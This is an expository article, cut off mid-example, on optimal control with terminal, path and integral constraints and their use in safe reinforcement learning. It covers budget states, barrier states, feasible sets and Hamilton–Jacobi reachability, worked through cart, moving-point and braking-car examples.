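# Optimal control with terminal and end-point constraints, and what it implies for safe learning

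## Systems, plans, policies and constraints

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time while minimizing some quantity. It grew out of the calculus of variations, the older study of best curves and shapes, and took its modern form in the 1950s in the Soviet Union and the United States. Typical problems are sending a rocket to the moon using the least fuel, or producing a given amount of a chemical in the least time. Many include a condition on how the run must end, such as the rocket reaching the moon. A limit on the total harm or fuel of a run has the same form, so the theory matters to people who train machines to act safely.

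### A cart on a line

A cart of unit mass stands at position 0 on a straight, frictionless track. It has one unit of time to reach position 1 and come to rest there. *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization* (Kelly, 2017) works through this problem with a sliding block instead of a cart.

The state, x, consists of the variables that, together with future controls and disturbances, determine how the system evolves. For the cart these are its position q and its velocity v. Position alone would not do, since a cart at the halfway mark may be racing or standing still. The control, u, is the force that the motor applies. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, here

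dq/dt = v, dv/dt = u,

and for a general system dx/dt = f(t, x, u).

Many different pushes bring the cart to its goal, so the problem needs a measure of which one is best. A running cost L builds up at every moment, and a terminal cost K depends only on the state at the final time T. The total is

J(u) = ∫₀ᵀ L(t, x(t), u(t)) dt + K(x(T)).

Kelly's first version has L = u² and no terminal cost, so the cost grows with the square of the force. Pushing with force 4 for half the time and braking with force 4 for the other half completes the task at a cost of 16. The optimal solution is u(t) = 6 − 12t, which has a cost of 12. The force starts at 6, falls to zero at the midpoint and then brakes increasingly hard.

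The designer can replace the requirement to finish exactly at 1 and at rest with a terminal cost, which is a penalty for missing that target. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the sum of the squared position error and the squared final velocity. The optimal run then ends at about 0.90, with the cart still moving forward at 0.05, because the penalty for a small miss is smaller than the extra control effort needed to avoid it.

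### Plans and policies

The formula 6 − 12t is a plan, which engineers also call open-loop control: a schedule of controls over time, fixed in advance for one starting point. A policy, or feedback, is a rule that gives the control from what the controller observes now. The policy that corresponds to the cart's plan is

u = 6(1 − q)/(1 − t)² − 4v/(1 − t).

This is the opening force of the cheapest plan for the distance and time that remain, given the current velocity.

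At the start the policy gives a force of 6, and along the planned path its two terms combine to give 6 − 12t at every moment, the same force as the plan. They agree because, if the model is exact and the cart starts where the plan assumes, the state at time t follows from t alone, and measuring it adds no information. For the same reason, a plan can be recovered from a policy. In *Dynamic Programming*, a lecture at the University of Freiburg, Boedecker and Diehl recover the optimal plan by simulating the system from its fixed starting state and applying the policy at each step.

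Suppose a knock at the halfway time cuts the cart's speed from 1.5 to 1. Under the plan, the forces continue as before, and the cart finishes at 0.75, rolling backwards at a speed of 0.5. Under the policy, the lower speed produces a forward force of 4 instead of the plan's 0 at that moment, and the cart still stops at 1. The integral of squared force over the whole run is 14 instead of 12. But the policy's formula divides by the time left, so correcting a knock just before the end would require a force that no real motor can supply.

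A controller can also get feedback by computing a new plan from the current state at short intervals, a technique called model predictive control. Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) proved that, for nonlinear systems with random noise, replanning in this way comes within order ε⁴ of the best possible policy, where ε scales the noise. Replanning is therefore nearly optimal when the noise is small, but this type of result offers little assurance about a rare, large shock.

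The two classical methods of optimal control differ in whether they produce a plan or a policy. The maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, gives conditions that every optimal plan from a given start must meet. It attaches a multiplier, the costate p, to the dynamics and reduces the search to ordinary differential equations along a single path. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in a 1957 book, works backwards from the final time to compute the value function V, the lowest cost achievable from each state onwards. The result is a policy, which Bellman described as "the optimal decision to be made at any state of the system" (quoted in Liberzon's 2011 textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control*), but the computation grows steeply with the number of state variables.

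### Three kinds of constraint

A terminal or end-point constraint is a condition that the state must meet at the final time. For example, someone driving to a six o'clock airport check-in must be there at six but can take any route. The condition may require a single state, as it does for the cart, or allow any state in a region, which Liberzon calls a target set. The final time may also be free, as in Liberzon's example of parking a car at a given point as soon as possible with acceleration limited to between −1 and 1.

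A path constraint must hold at all times. For the driver, it is the speed limit. Kelly gives the example of a walking robot whose foot must stay above the ground throughout a step.

An integral constraint limits a quantity added up over the whole run, such as the fuel the driver can burn on one tank. The oldest well-known example is Dido's problem, in which a boundary of given length must enclose as much land as possible. The solutions are arcs of circles.

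The cart shows how path and integral constraints differ. Its best plan reaches a top speed of 1.5, so a speed limit of 1.2 rules it out, and the violation occurs over an identifiable stretch of time. If fuel use is proportional to the size of the force, the plan uses 3 units in total. A fuel cap of 2.5 therefore also rules it out, but the violation can't be traced to any single moment. The best plan within the cap starts with a force of about 8.3, coasts through the middle at a steady 1.25 and brakes late. Its value on the original measure is about 13.9.

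Whether a push is permissible at time t depends on how much fuel the earlier pushes have burned, which position and velocity do not determine. Adding the remaining fuel budget, z, to the state solves this and turns the integral constraint into a terminal one.

A plan is feasible if it obeys the dynamics and meets all the constraints. An optimal plan is a feasible plan that minimizes the objective. Some problems have no feasible plan, and therefore no optimal one. For example, no force can move the cart one unit of distance in one unit of time under a speed limit of 0.9.

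### Randomness and unknown dynamics

A real cart can slip or be pushed by wind, so its motion is partly random. The standard model for decisions under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions (another word for controls), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight. A policy now assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and the aim is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the cart problem, divided into short time steps, is the special case of an MDP in which every action has one certain outcome.

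A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second quantity c, a safety cost, and a cap b on its expected total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ b.

The sums are over time steps, and γ can be 1 for runs of finite length. There may be several such costs, each with its own cap.

The E stands for the average over runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in some runs. For example, a delivery robot with a cap of 1 on expected damage meets the cap exactly if it does no damage in nine runs out of ten and 10 units in the tenth. Gu and colleagues also list a stricter, probabilistic form, in which the total must stay within b with probability at least η. Setting η to 1 gives an almost-sure constraint, which must hold in every run except for a set of runs of probability zero. They separate all these cumulative limits from instantaneous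 ones, which apply at each step and correspond to path constraints.

Policies can also differ in how much of the past they use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) distinguishes memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, from policies that use a bounded number of past observations or the entire history. The difference matters when a constraint limits a total accumulated over a run. Two runs may reach the same place at the same speed, one with its full allowance left and the other with none, and a memoryless policy based only on the physical state treats them identically.

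Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for solving an MDP when the transition probabilities are unknown. An algorithm tries actions, records what follows and adjusts the policy to increase expected reward. Some methods first fit a model of the dynamics to the records and then plan with it. Model-free methods improve the policy directly from the observed transitions. For a cart of unknown mass on a sticky track, we can no longer use the formula 6 − 12t, so the algorithm needs data from new or earlier pushes to learn how the cart responds.

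### Safe learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes safe reinforcement learning as the study of how to learn and deploy policies that perform well while respecting safety requirements. Safe deployment requires the finished policy to keep the constraint. Safe learning requires that nothing intolerable happens during training, when the policy is still bad and the algorithm is trying things out. A crash in a simulator wastes only a few seconds of computing, so only the deployment requirement applies there, though the simulator may be wrong. A robot that learns on a factory floor has to meet both requirements.

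The CMDP's cap on expected cost applies only to the final policy, not to the policies an algorithm runs while learning. A training process could therefore wreck a thousand robots and still deliver a policy with an expected cost below b. By the textbook's standard, a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly is not acceptable, however good it eventually becomes.

Safety during training is the harder of the two requirements. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, when the dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, and every interaction with the world is to some degree an experiment that may end in catastrophic failure. The paper's method fits a set of plausible models to the data and looks for a policy that satisfies the constraints under the worst of them. This seems the natural response, but a policy that passes the check can still do harm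 if the real system behaves worse than every model in the set.

Caution can also reduce performance. Gu and colleagues warn that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe while it learns, but capping the cost at zero or below can lead to very poor reward.

Under a more forgiving standard, which their review takes from Moldovan and Abbeel, an agent is safe if it can get from each state it visits to any other state it visits, so that its errors are reversible. This standard suits a robot exploring a building, but it works badly for a cap on accumulated harm, because returning to its starting point does not undo the robot's radiation dose or replace the fuel it has burned.

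## Writing a safety limit as an end-point constraint

Adding the remaining budget to the state, as with the cart's fuel, turns an integral limit into a terminal constraint.

### From an integral to a budget

Let l(x, u) be the rate at which a run does harm or uses up a resource. It is never negative. Let d be the total that the designer allows. The limit is

∫₀ᵀ l(x(t), u(t)) dt ≤ d.

The remaining budget at time t is the allowance minus everything spent so far:

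z(t) = d − ∫₀ᵗ l(x(s), u(s)) ds.

The integral of l is zero at the start, so z(0) = d. Differentiating z gives dz/dt = −l(x, u), which has the same form as the other dynamics because the rate of change depends only on the current state and control. At the final time, z(T) equals d minus the integral over the whole run, so the run meets the limit exactly when z(T) ≥ 0. Extending the state to (x, z) therefore replaces the integral constraint with a terminal one.

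For the cart with a fuel cap of 2.5, l is the size of the force. Under the plan 6 − 12t, the budget starts at 2.5, falls to 1 halfway through, reaches zero at about t = 0.91 and ends at −0.5. The best plan within the cap ends with a budget of zero.

This device predates its use for safety. Textbooks use it to convert one kind of objective into another. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) adds a state that records the running reward, so that only a terminal reward remains, and then extends the maximum principle from this simpler problem to the general one. Conversely, Cliff's lecture slides, *Mayer Cost Functional*, turn a terminal cost into an integral. He adds a state that starts at zero, changes at a rate set by a new, unrestricted control, and must equal the terminal cost at the end. The integral of the new control therefore equals the terminal cost.

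Kumar and Vladimirsky (2009), in *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control and optimal control subject to integral constraints*, describe their budget variables as generalizing this conversion. They credit Isaacs, who studied games between opposing controllers, with an earlier use of extra states for integral limits. They contribute a practical numerical method and test it on flight planning under a fuel limit and on robots that must limit their exposure to observers.

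The starting budget can also be the unknown to solve for. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the cost of reaching a goal, while avoiding an unsafe region, as spending from a budget z₀. Any z₀ that lets a run reach the goal without overspending is an upper bound on the minimum cost, so the smallest such z₀ is the minimum cost.

### When the end condition covers the whole run

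Since l is never negative, z never rises. If z(T) ≥ 0, then z was at least as large at every earlier time, so it was never negative. The single end condition therefore allows the same runs as the path constraint z(t) ≥ 0.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a method for reinforcement learning under almost-sure limits, uses this equivalence to replace one constraint with infinitely many, one for each time step. Although this adds constraints, it lets the learner check the budget at every step, and the method can build the limit into the step cost by making that cost infinite once the budget is exceeded. *Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (2020) gives an example in both forms, first with a cap on the running total at all times and then with a boundary condition. In both, a control that switches between its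 extreme values gives an admissible run.

The equivalence fails if z can increase. Suppose an electric robot starts with 1 unit of charge, uses 2 units in the first hour and gains 1.5 at a charging point in the second. Its remaining charge at the end is z(T) = 0.5, which satisfies the end-point constraint. But z would be −1 after the first hour, and a battery can't hold negative charge. Here the designer has to impose z(t) ≥ 0 at every time.

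The right condition depends on what the quantity measures. An annual emissions quota that permits offsets can reasonably be checked only at the end of the year, but a limit on injuries must hold throughout, because a later credit doesn't undo an injury. For accumulated harm, the safer choice is to keep l nonnegative, so that the total can't fall later in a run.

Takei, Chen and colleagues (2011) work out the refundable case in *Optimal control with reset-renewable resources*. They require the budget to stay nonnegative at every step and treat any resource above the maximum as lost, as when a driver tries to overfill a tank. Two cars with the same amount of fuel but different tank sizes may therefore have different best routes.

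They focus mainly on budgets that return to their maximum whenever the system enters a certain region. For example, a vehicle may be allowed only a limited time in an enemy's view at a stretch, with the full allowance restored each time it reaches cover. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) applies renewable budgets to robots that don't know the whole map. The planner builds trees of paths from the renewal regions found so far, and each path back to a region uses as little of the budget as possible.

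### Daryin and Kurzhanski's reserve

Sootla and colleagues trace their approach to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*. The two authors, at Moscow State University, studied devices with a restricted range of control and a limited supply of fuel. With their reserve k written as z, the system is

dx/dt = A(t)x + B(t)u + C(t)v, dz/dt = −‖u‖²,

where ‖u‖² is a weighted sum of the squared controls. The physical dynamics are linear. The control u must lie in a given set at every time, which is a hard bound, and the condition z(t) ≥ 0 limits the total energy that the control can use. The disturbance v, such as wind, also lies in a known set, but the controller doesn't know which value it will take. There are no probabilities in the problem, so any guarantee has to hold for every disturbance in the set. The same authors, with their names transliterated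 differently, had dealt with the case without disturbances in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Two Types of Constraints* (2001).

The set of acceptable final positions, M(z), may depend on the final reserve z. This set can't shrink as z grows, so a craft that arrives with more fuel left may face a looser docking requirement. The set is empty for z < 0, so a run that uses more than its allowance doesn't count as arriving, wherever it ends.

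Daryin and Kurzhanski then look for the set of positions and reserves from which the control can guarantee arrival, and for a feedback rule U(t, x, z) that does so. The rule takes the current reserve z as an input and switches the control off if z is negative. Their open-loop plans depend on the reserve only through its starting value.

This problem is easier than many safety problems because only the control drains the reserve. The disturbance can push the system away from the target, but the controller can always stop draining the reserve by setting u to zero. The hard part is reaching the target with what is left. A robot in a radioactive room, by contrast, keeps accumulating dose even when it stands still. There l depends on x as well as u, and a controller that waits too long may have no way left to stay within the limit.

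### A moving point

Daryin and Kurzhanski illustrate their feedback rule with a one-dimensional problem. Without a disturbance, and with a single point as the target, a problem of this kind becomes

dx/dt = u, |u| ≤ 1, dz/dt = −u²,

with z(0) = d and the end conditions x(T) = 0 and z(T) ≥ 0. The control is now a velocity rather than a force, so the physical state is a single number and the augmented state (x, z) fits on a flat diagram.

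Suppose the point starts at x = 1 with a budget of 0.6 and has 2 units of time. At half speed, u = −0.5, it uses 0.25 of the budget per unit of time and reaches the target exactly on time, with 0.1 of the budget left. At full speed, u = −1, it uses 1 per unit of time, so the budget runs out at t = 0.6, with the point at x = 0.4 and 1.4 units of time remaining. It has to stop there because any further movement would make z negative.

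The energy needed to cover a fixed distance at constant speed is proportional to that speed. Moving more slowly uses less of the budget but takes longer, so a deadline limits how much the point can save. A designer can add a task cost to this problem without changing either equation.

### Steps and discounting

Reinforcement learning usually works in time steps and often discounts later costs. The limit is then Σ γᵗ lₜ ≤ d. Subtracting the discounted costs one by one gives the unspent amount

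wₜ = d − (l₀ + γl₁ + … + γᵗlₜ).

Each new cost enters with the factor γᵗ, so the rule for updating w depends on the time. Sootla and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling. They define zₜ as wₜ₋₁/γᵗ, the amount unspent before step t, expressed in the units of step t. Substituting wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − γᵗlₜ gives

zₜ₊₁ = wₜ/γᵗ⁺¹ = (wₜ₋₁ − γᵗlₜ)/γᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − lₜ)/γ.

The budget updates as z' = (z − l)/γ, with z(0) = d. The next budget depends only on the current budget and cost, so the augmented state again contains everything needed for the next step.

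Take d = 10 and γ = 0.9, with costs of 1, 4 and 2 in the first three steps:

- after the first step, z = (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10
- after the second, z = (10 − 4)/0.9 ≈ 6.67
- after the third, z = (6.67 − 2)/0.9 ≈ 5.19.

The original sum gives the same answer. The discounted costs are 1, 3.6 and 1.62, which leaves 3.78 of the budget, and dividing by 0.9³ gives 5.19.

The first step spent 1 and left the rescaled budget unchanged. A step without any cost would have raised it to 11.1, so the rescaled budget can rise even though costs are never negative. The argument about end conditions still holds because z has the same sign as the unspent amount w, which never rises, so z stays negative once it falls below zero.

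The example also shows that a discounted limit can allow unbounded total harm. A system that does 1 unit of harm at every step, forever, keeps its budget at 10 and never breaks the limit, because its discounted total is only 10. With γ = 0.9, a unit of harm at step 50 counts for about 0.005. To cap the actual harm over a finite run, γ = 1 is the natural choice, and the update becomes plain subtraction, z' = z − l.

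In a random system, z(T) varies from run to run. The CMDP's cap constrains only the average of z(T), while Sootla and colleagues want the constraint to hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) recognize in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that confusing the two causes trouble. They learn policies from fixed datasets under a cap on expected cost, and their simplest budget follows the same update. An action is permissible if the lowest expected cost after taking it fits within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, there is no discounting, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to a state where the least possible further cost is 2. The expected cost is 1, so the action is permissible. But in half of the runs the robot reaches the second state with a budget of only 1, and the rule then permits no action, even though the average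 cost over all runs is within the cap. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use the exact remaining budget for deterministic systems and track a different quantity in random ones.

### Several limits, and limits on peaks

If a robot has a cap on fuel and another on radiation, it needs two budgets. A single budget for the sum would let the robot exceed one cap by staying far enough below the other. Merging two caps of 10 into one cap of 20, for example, would permit a radiation dose of 18 as long as the robot used no more than 2 units of fuel.

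Each budget adds a dimension to the problem, so with n physical variables and r integral limits, Kumar and Vladimirsky solve an equation in n + r dimensions. On a graph, Takei and colleagues copy each location once for each possible budget level. A map of 1,000 locations with budget levels from 0 to 100 becomes a graph of 101,000 nodes, and a second budget of the same size would raise this to about 10 million.

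Other limits apply to a peak, such as the highest temperature a motor reaches. The extra state is then a running maximum, m, updated by m' = max(m, c), where c is the current reading. Readings of 60, 75, 70 and 80 degrees give maxima of 60, 75, 75 and 80. A limit of 85 degrees on the peak becomes the end condition m(T) ≤ 85.

A fixed limit that must hold in every run doesn't need the extra variable, because the path constraint c ≤ 85 enforces it without tracking the past peak. The running maximum is useful when the best action now depends on how high the peak has already been. For example, under an electricity demand charge, the customer pays for the highest power draw of the billing period. A factory that has already drawn 50 kilowatts can do so again without raising the charge, but one that has stayed below 30 would pay more if it drew 50. *Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework*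 (2018), which covers battery scheduling and demand charges, describes the added state as the part of the history needed to make the correct decision now.

Risk measures can also require a larger state. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) evaluates the peak by its conditional value at risk, roughly the average peak in the worst x% of runs, for a chosen x. Dynamic programming on the physical state alone can't compute this quantity, so the method adds a running maximum to the state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) uses the same update and notes two drawbacks. A policy on the larger state takes more computation, and the optimal policy also depends on where the run started and on the chosen level of risk aversion.

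In continuous time the maximum is harder to handle because it is not differentiable. Molina, Rapaport and Ramirez (2022), in *Equivalent formulations of optimal control problems with maximum cost and applications*, give several ways round this for the problem of making the peak of a quantity y as low as possible. In one, m is a constant ceiling, with dm/dt = 0 and m ≥ y throughout, and the optimizer lowers the ceiling as far as it can. Since the starting value of m is free, this version doesn't suit dynamic programming. Another version starts m at y(0) and sets

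dm/dt = max(dy/dt, 0)(1 − v),

where v is an additional control between 0 and 1. With v = 0, m climbs whenever y climbs. With v = 1 it stays still, which the constraint m ≥ y permits while y is below its earlier peak. Minimizing m(T) then makes it equal to the highest value of y.

### Barrier states

Another kind of extra variable for path constraints uses a barrier function. Let h(x) be positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. A barrier function, such as 1/h(x), grows without limit as the system approaches the edge. If a cart at position q must stay short of a wall at position 1.2, then h = 1.2 − q, and 1/h is 1 at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 1.1 and 100 at q = 1.19.

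*Safety Embedded Control of Nonlinear Systems via Barrier States* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2021) adds a state that follows this function. The barrier state has its own differential equation, and as long as it stays finite, the system has not reached the edge. A controller that brings the augmented system to rest at a chosen point therefore keeps it safe on the way, at least from starting points close enough to the target.

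Almubarak and colleagues prove that, with the right starting value, the barrier state always equals the barrier function's value at the present state x, minus a constant, so anyone who knows x can calculate it. Two runs that arrive at the same position and speed therefore have the same barrier state, whatever happened earlier. A budget is also an extra variable used to warn of a violation, but its value depends on what happened earlier in the run.

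Their remaining budgets can still differ, and that can change the best action. In a small example graph from Takei and colleagues, each exposed location uses 1 unit of budget. From the fourth location, the lowest-cost route to the target has a cost of 5 but requires a budget of 4. With a budget of 3, the best route has a cost of 6, and with less than 3 there is no route.

A budget can also be redundant. If a train only moves forward and uses a fixed amount of fuel per kilometre, its position already determines how much fuel remains. But budgets and running maxima generally record information about the past that the physical state lacks, while a barrier state adds no such information.

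A barrier state is useful for designing the controller. Almubarak and colleagues take an unstable linear system that must stay out of a disc and design a control law that is linear in the two physical variables and the barrier state. They use a standard design method for linear systems, but because the barrier state is a nonlinear function of position, the law can steer the system around the disc in simulation.

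Because of this redundancy, a stabilizing controller might not exist for the augmented system if the barrier state only copied the barrier function's rate of change. The 2021 method therefore includes a correction that pulls the barrier state back to the barrier function's value whenever the two differ.

With several path constraints, the designer can use one barrier state for each or combine them. *Nearly Optimal Nonlinear Safe Control with BaS-SDRE* (Almubarak, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2025) combines them by adding the reciprocals 1/h for all the constraints, so the sum grows without bound as the system approaches the boundary of any one constraint. This keeps the state vector short, but the combined function can be highly nonlinear, and the designer can no longer tune the response to each constraint separately.

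## Checking that the constraint can be met

A limit written as z(T) ≥ 0 may be impossible to meet. A robot may start with too small a budget for its task, or use so much of it early that nothing it does later can keep it within the limit. The feasible set consists of the augmented states (x, z) from which some policy can still meet every constraint. This set depends on the time left in the run.

In a system without randomness, a run that leaves the feasible set can't get back in, because a state with a way back would also have a way to meet the constraints, and so would already be in the set. The violation may come much later, when it is too late to prevent it.

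### The moving point's feasible set

The moving point from the previous section has position x and velocity u. Its speed is at most 1, and it uses u² of its budget per unit of time. At the final time T, it must be at x = 0 with remaining budget z ≥ 0. The time left is τ = T − t.

The speed limit gives one condition. In time τ the point can travel a distance of at most τ, so |x| ≤ τ.

The budget gives another. At a steady speed of |x|/τ, the trip to 0 uses (x/τ)² per unit of time, or x²/τ in total. An uneven speed uses more, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

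x² = (∫u dt)² ≤ τ ∫u² dt.

Every control that reaches 0 on time therefore spends at least x²/τ, and the budget must cover that. Together the conditions are

|x| ≤ τ and x² ≤ zτ.

They are also sufficient, since the steady velocity u = −x/τ then respects the speed limit and stays within the budget.

In this example, τ = 2. The point x = 1 with z = 0.6 is feasible, because 1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ 1.2. The point x = 2.5 with z = 4 has enough budget, since 6.25 ≤ 8, but it is too far away to arrive in time. The point x = 1.5 with z = 1 is near enough, but it fails the budget condition because the trip uses at least 1.125.

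A run at full speed from x = 1 with z = 0.6 leaves the feasible set after t = 1/3, well before it exhausts its budget at t = 0.6, so an alarm that went off only at zero budget would come too late. At time t the run has x = 1 − t, z = 0.6 − t and τ = 2 − t, which satisfy the budget condition only until t = 1/3. At that moment the remaining budget is about 0.27, and the only control that can still meet the constraint is a steady speed of 0.4 towards the target.

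Most systems have no such formula, but we can compute the feasible set backwards from the target. With no time left, the set F(0) is the target itself: x = 0 and z ≥ 0. A state belongs to the set one step of length h earlier if some permitted control takes it into the later set:

F(τ + h) = {(x, z) : (x + uh, z − u²h) ∈ F(τ) for some |u| ≤ 1}.

One step before the end, the only useful control is u = −x/h, which requires |x| ≤ h and z ≥ x²/h. Two steps before the end, the least control effort is x²/(2h), achieved by covering half the distance in each step. This matches the formula with τ = 2h. For other dynamics, only the expression for the next state changes.

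The budget condition can also be written as z ≥ m, where m is the least further harm with which the run can still meet its other constraints. For the moving point, m = x²/τ if |x| ≤ τ, and otherwise m is infinite. The condition takes this form for any single budget that only falls and has no other effect on the system, because a larger budget never rules out a control. We can therefore check feasibility by solving an ordinary optimal control problem in x alone that minimizes the harm, then comparing the minimum with z.

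When there are two budgets, showing that each can be met separately does not show that both can be met together. Suppose a robot has only two routes. One uses 1 unit of fuel and gives a radiation dose of 5, and the other uses 5 units of fuel and gives a dose of 1. If fuel and dose are each capped at 2, the robot can meet either cap but not both.

### Wind, and what the controller knows about it

Now let a wind v push the point, so that dx/dt = u + v. We know that |v| never exceeds 0.25, but we can't predict v. No control can guarantee arrival at a single point in this wind, so let the target be the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The point starts at x = 0 with 2 units of time left. We want the smallest budget that guarantees arrival for any such wind.

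Daryin and Kurzhanski bracket the feasible set between the solutions of two simpler problems. In the max-min problem, the controller is given the whole course of the wind before it selects a plan. The worst wind blows steadily at 0.25 and would carry the point 0.5, and the plan must cancel 0.4 of that. A steady speed of 0.2 does this at a cost of 0.08. Since a real controller has less information, the max-min set contains the true feasible set.

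In the min-max problem, the controller fixes its whole plan before any wind blows. The wind can then shift the final position by 0.5 in either direction. The possible final positions span an interval of length 1, which can't fit inside a target of length 0.2, so no budget is large enough and the min-max set is empty. A controller that observes the position during the run can do at least as well, so the true feasible set contains the min-max set.

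A bracket between 0.08 and no solution is of little use. Daryin and Kurzhanski narrow it by dividing the run into short steps. They solve both problems for the last step, use each resulting set as the target for the step before, and continue back to the start.

In the min-max version with five time steps of 0.4, the controller now reads the position at the beginning of each step and sets its control for that step only. The wind can move the point by at most 0.1 per step. The controller waits through the first step, after which the point is within 0.1 of zero. In each later step it makes the move that would return the point to zero without wind, so the point ends each step, and the run, within 0.1 of zero, which is inside the target. A correction of 0.1 needs a speed of 0.25 and costs 0.025, so four of them cost 0.1.

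A budget of 0.1 is now enough, whereas no budget was enough without new observations. The required budget falls to about 0.089 with ten steps and about 0.081 with a hundred. The max-min version requires 0.08 regardless of the number of steps, so the bounds converge as that number grows.

This construction comes from Pontryagin's work on differential games, in which two controllers with opposing aims act on one system. Kurzhanskii and Melnikov (2000), in *On the problem of control synthesis*, applied it to linear systems with hard bounds on the control and the disturbance. The 2005 paper adds the limited reserve.

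Daryin and Kurzhanski's theorem gives conditions under which the bounds must converge. The physical dynamics must be linear, with known bounds that vary continuously in time, and only the control may drain the reserve. The target must be convex in position and reserve together, meaning that any point on the straight line between two acceptable endings is also acceptable. At every time, there must also be some reserve at which the max-min set contains a ball of positive radius however the steps are chosen, and the min-max set does too once the steps are short enough.

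Under these assumptions, each time has a threshold reserve. Above the threshold, the limits of the max-min and min-max sets both equal the true feasible set. Below it, both limits are empty. At the threshold, we can conclude from the theorem only that the max-min limit contains the min-max limit. The threshold for the windy run is 0.08, and a controller that observes the position only at fixed intervals needs a slightly larger reserve, however short the intervals are.

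The assumptions exclude some ordinary safety problems. A spacecraft that may dock at either of two separate ports has a nonconvex target. If the wind is stronger than the control, the sets vanish shortly before the end, and the condition about balls fails. The theorem also doesn't cover a radiation dose that depends on where the robot stands.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed bound. If the wind could reach 0.3, the run would need a budget above 0.125, and a budget of 0.1 might not be enough. For random disturbances that always stay within the bound, the worst-case guarantee implies an almost-sure one. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so there is always some chance of a gust too strong for the control to overcome, and no budget can guarantee arrival.

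### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard method for nonlinear dynamics and targets of any shape. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains how it determines whether the control can reach the target by computing a number. The designer chooses a function g that is zero or negative exactly on the target, such as the distance to the target's edge, with a minus sign inside. V(t, x) is the final value of g, starting from state x at time t, when the control is chosen to minimize it and the disturbance to maximize it. The control can guarantee arrival if V(t, x) is zero or less, so the feasible set at time t is a sublevel set of V.

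V satisfies the equation

∂V/∂t + minᵤ maxᵥ ∇V · f(x, u, v) = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

The equation means that V does not change over a very short step if the control and the disturbance are both chosen optimally. If there is a budget, x here includes z. Daryin and Kurzhanski derive an equation of the same kind, with the distance to the target as the final value.

The calculation gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it depend on the control at each instant, though not on later controls. A guarantee has to cover every possible wind, including the one that is worst for whatever the controller does, even though, as Bansal and colleagues point out, real wind doesn't react to a controller.

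The function g is evaluated only at the final time, which suits an end-point constraint. For a path constraint h(x) ≥ 0, *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (Wang, Dhande and Bansal, 2024) uses the lowest value of h over the rest of the run. V is the highest such minimum any control can achieve, so here the safe states are those with V ≥ 0. Where V is above zero, every control is safe for the moment. On the boundary, only controls that keep V from falling are safe. In both cases, the optimal policy determines which safe control to use.

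To calculate this V numerically, the designer lays a grid over the states and stores h at every grid point as the value for the final time. The program then goes back one step. At each grid point x it tries the available controls, finds the next state x' for each of them, and estimates V there from the stored values at neighbouring points. It keeps the best of these, unless h at the point itself is lower:

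V(x) ← min{h(x), maxᵤ V(x')}.

The program repeats this until it reaches the start of the run. If there are disturbances, it evaluates each control under the worst one. Software for this usually estimates the gradient of V from neighbouring grid points instead of simulating each control, but it still has to visit every grid point.

The method's main weakness is the size of its grid. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. At 8 bytes per number, a trillion points fill 8 terabytes for a single moment of the run. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) attributes the method's poor scaling to this exponential growth, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate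 for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) still cites the problem as a limit on the method's use in robotics.

Some systems split into smaller parts that can be solved separately and then recombined. Bansal and colleagues describe exact calculations that do this for six- and ten-dimensional models of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. When an exact split is impossible, a designer can treat some of the state variables as disturbances. This removes dimensions and gives a cautious result, because the calculation assumes the worst values of the variables removed. A shared budget may make splitting harder, since the rate at which it falls can depend on every part of the system at once. Neural networks that learn an approximation of V avoid the grid, but without further checks they also lose its guarantee.

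### A braking car

A car is travelling at 4 m/s towards a wall 10 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Let y be the distance to the wall and let v now stand for the speed. Under full braking the car needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

v² ≤ 2y.

At the start, 16 ≤ 20, and full braking would stop the car 2 m before the wall. This margin, y − v²/2, is also the car's value function as Wang and colleagues define it, if h is the distance to the wall and the run is long enough for the car to stop.

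Suppose model predictive control drives the car with a horizon of 2 seconds, meaning each new plan covers the next 2 seconds. The planner minimizes braking, subject only to the constraint that the car doesn't pass the wall within that time. Coasting covers 8 m and leaves the car 2 m short of the wall, so the planner chooses to coast because it meets the constraint with no braking.

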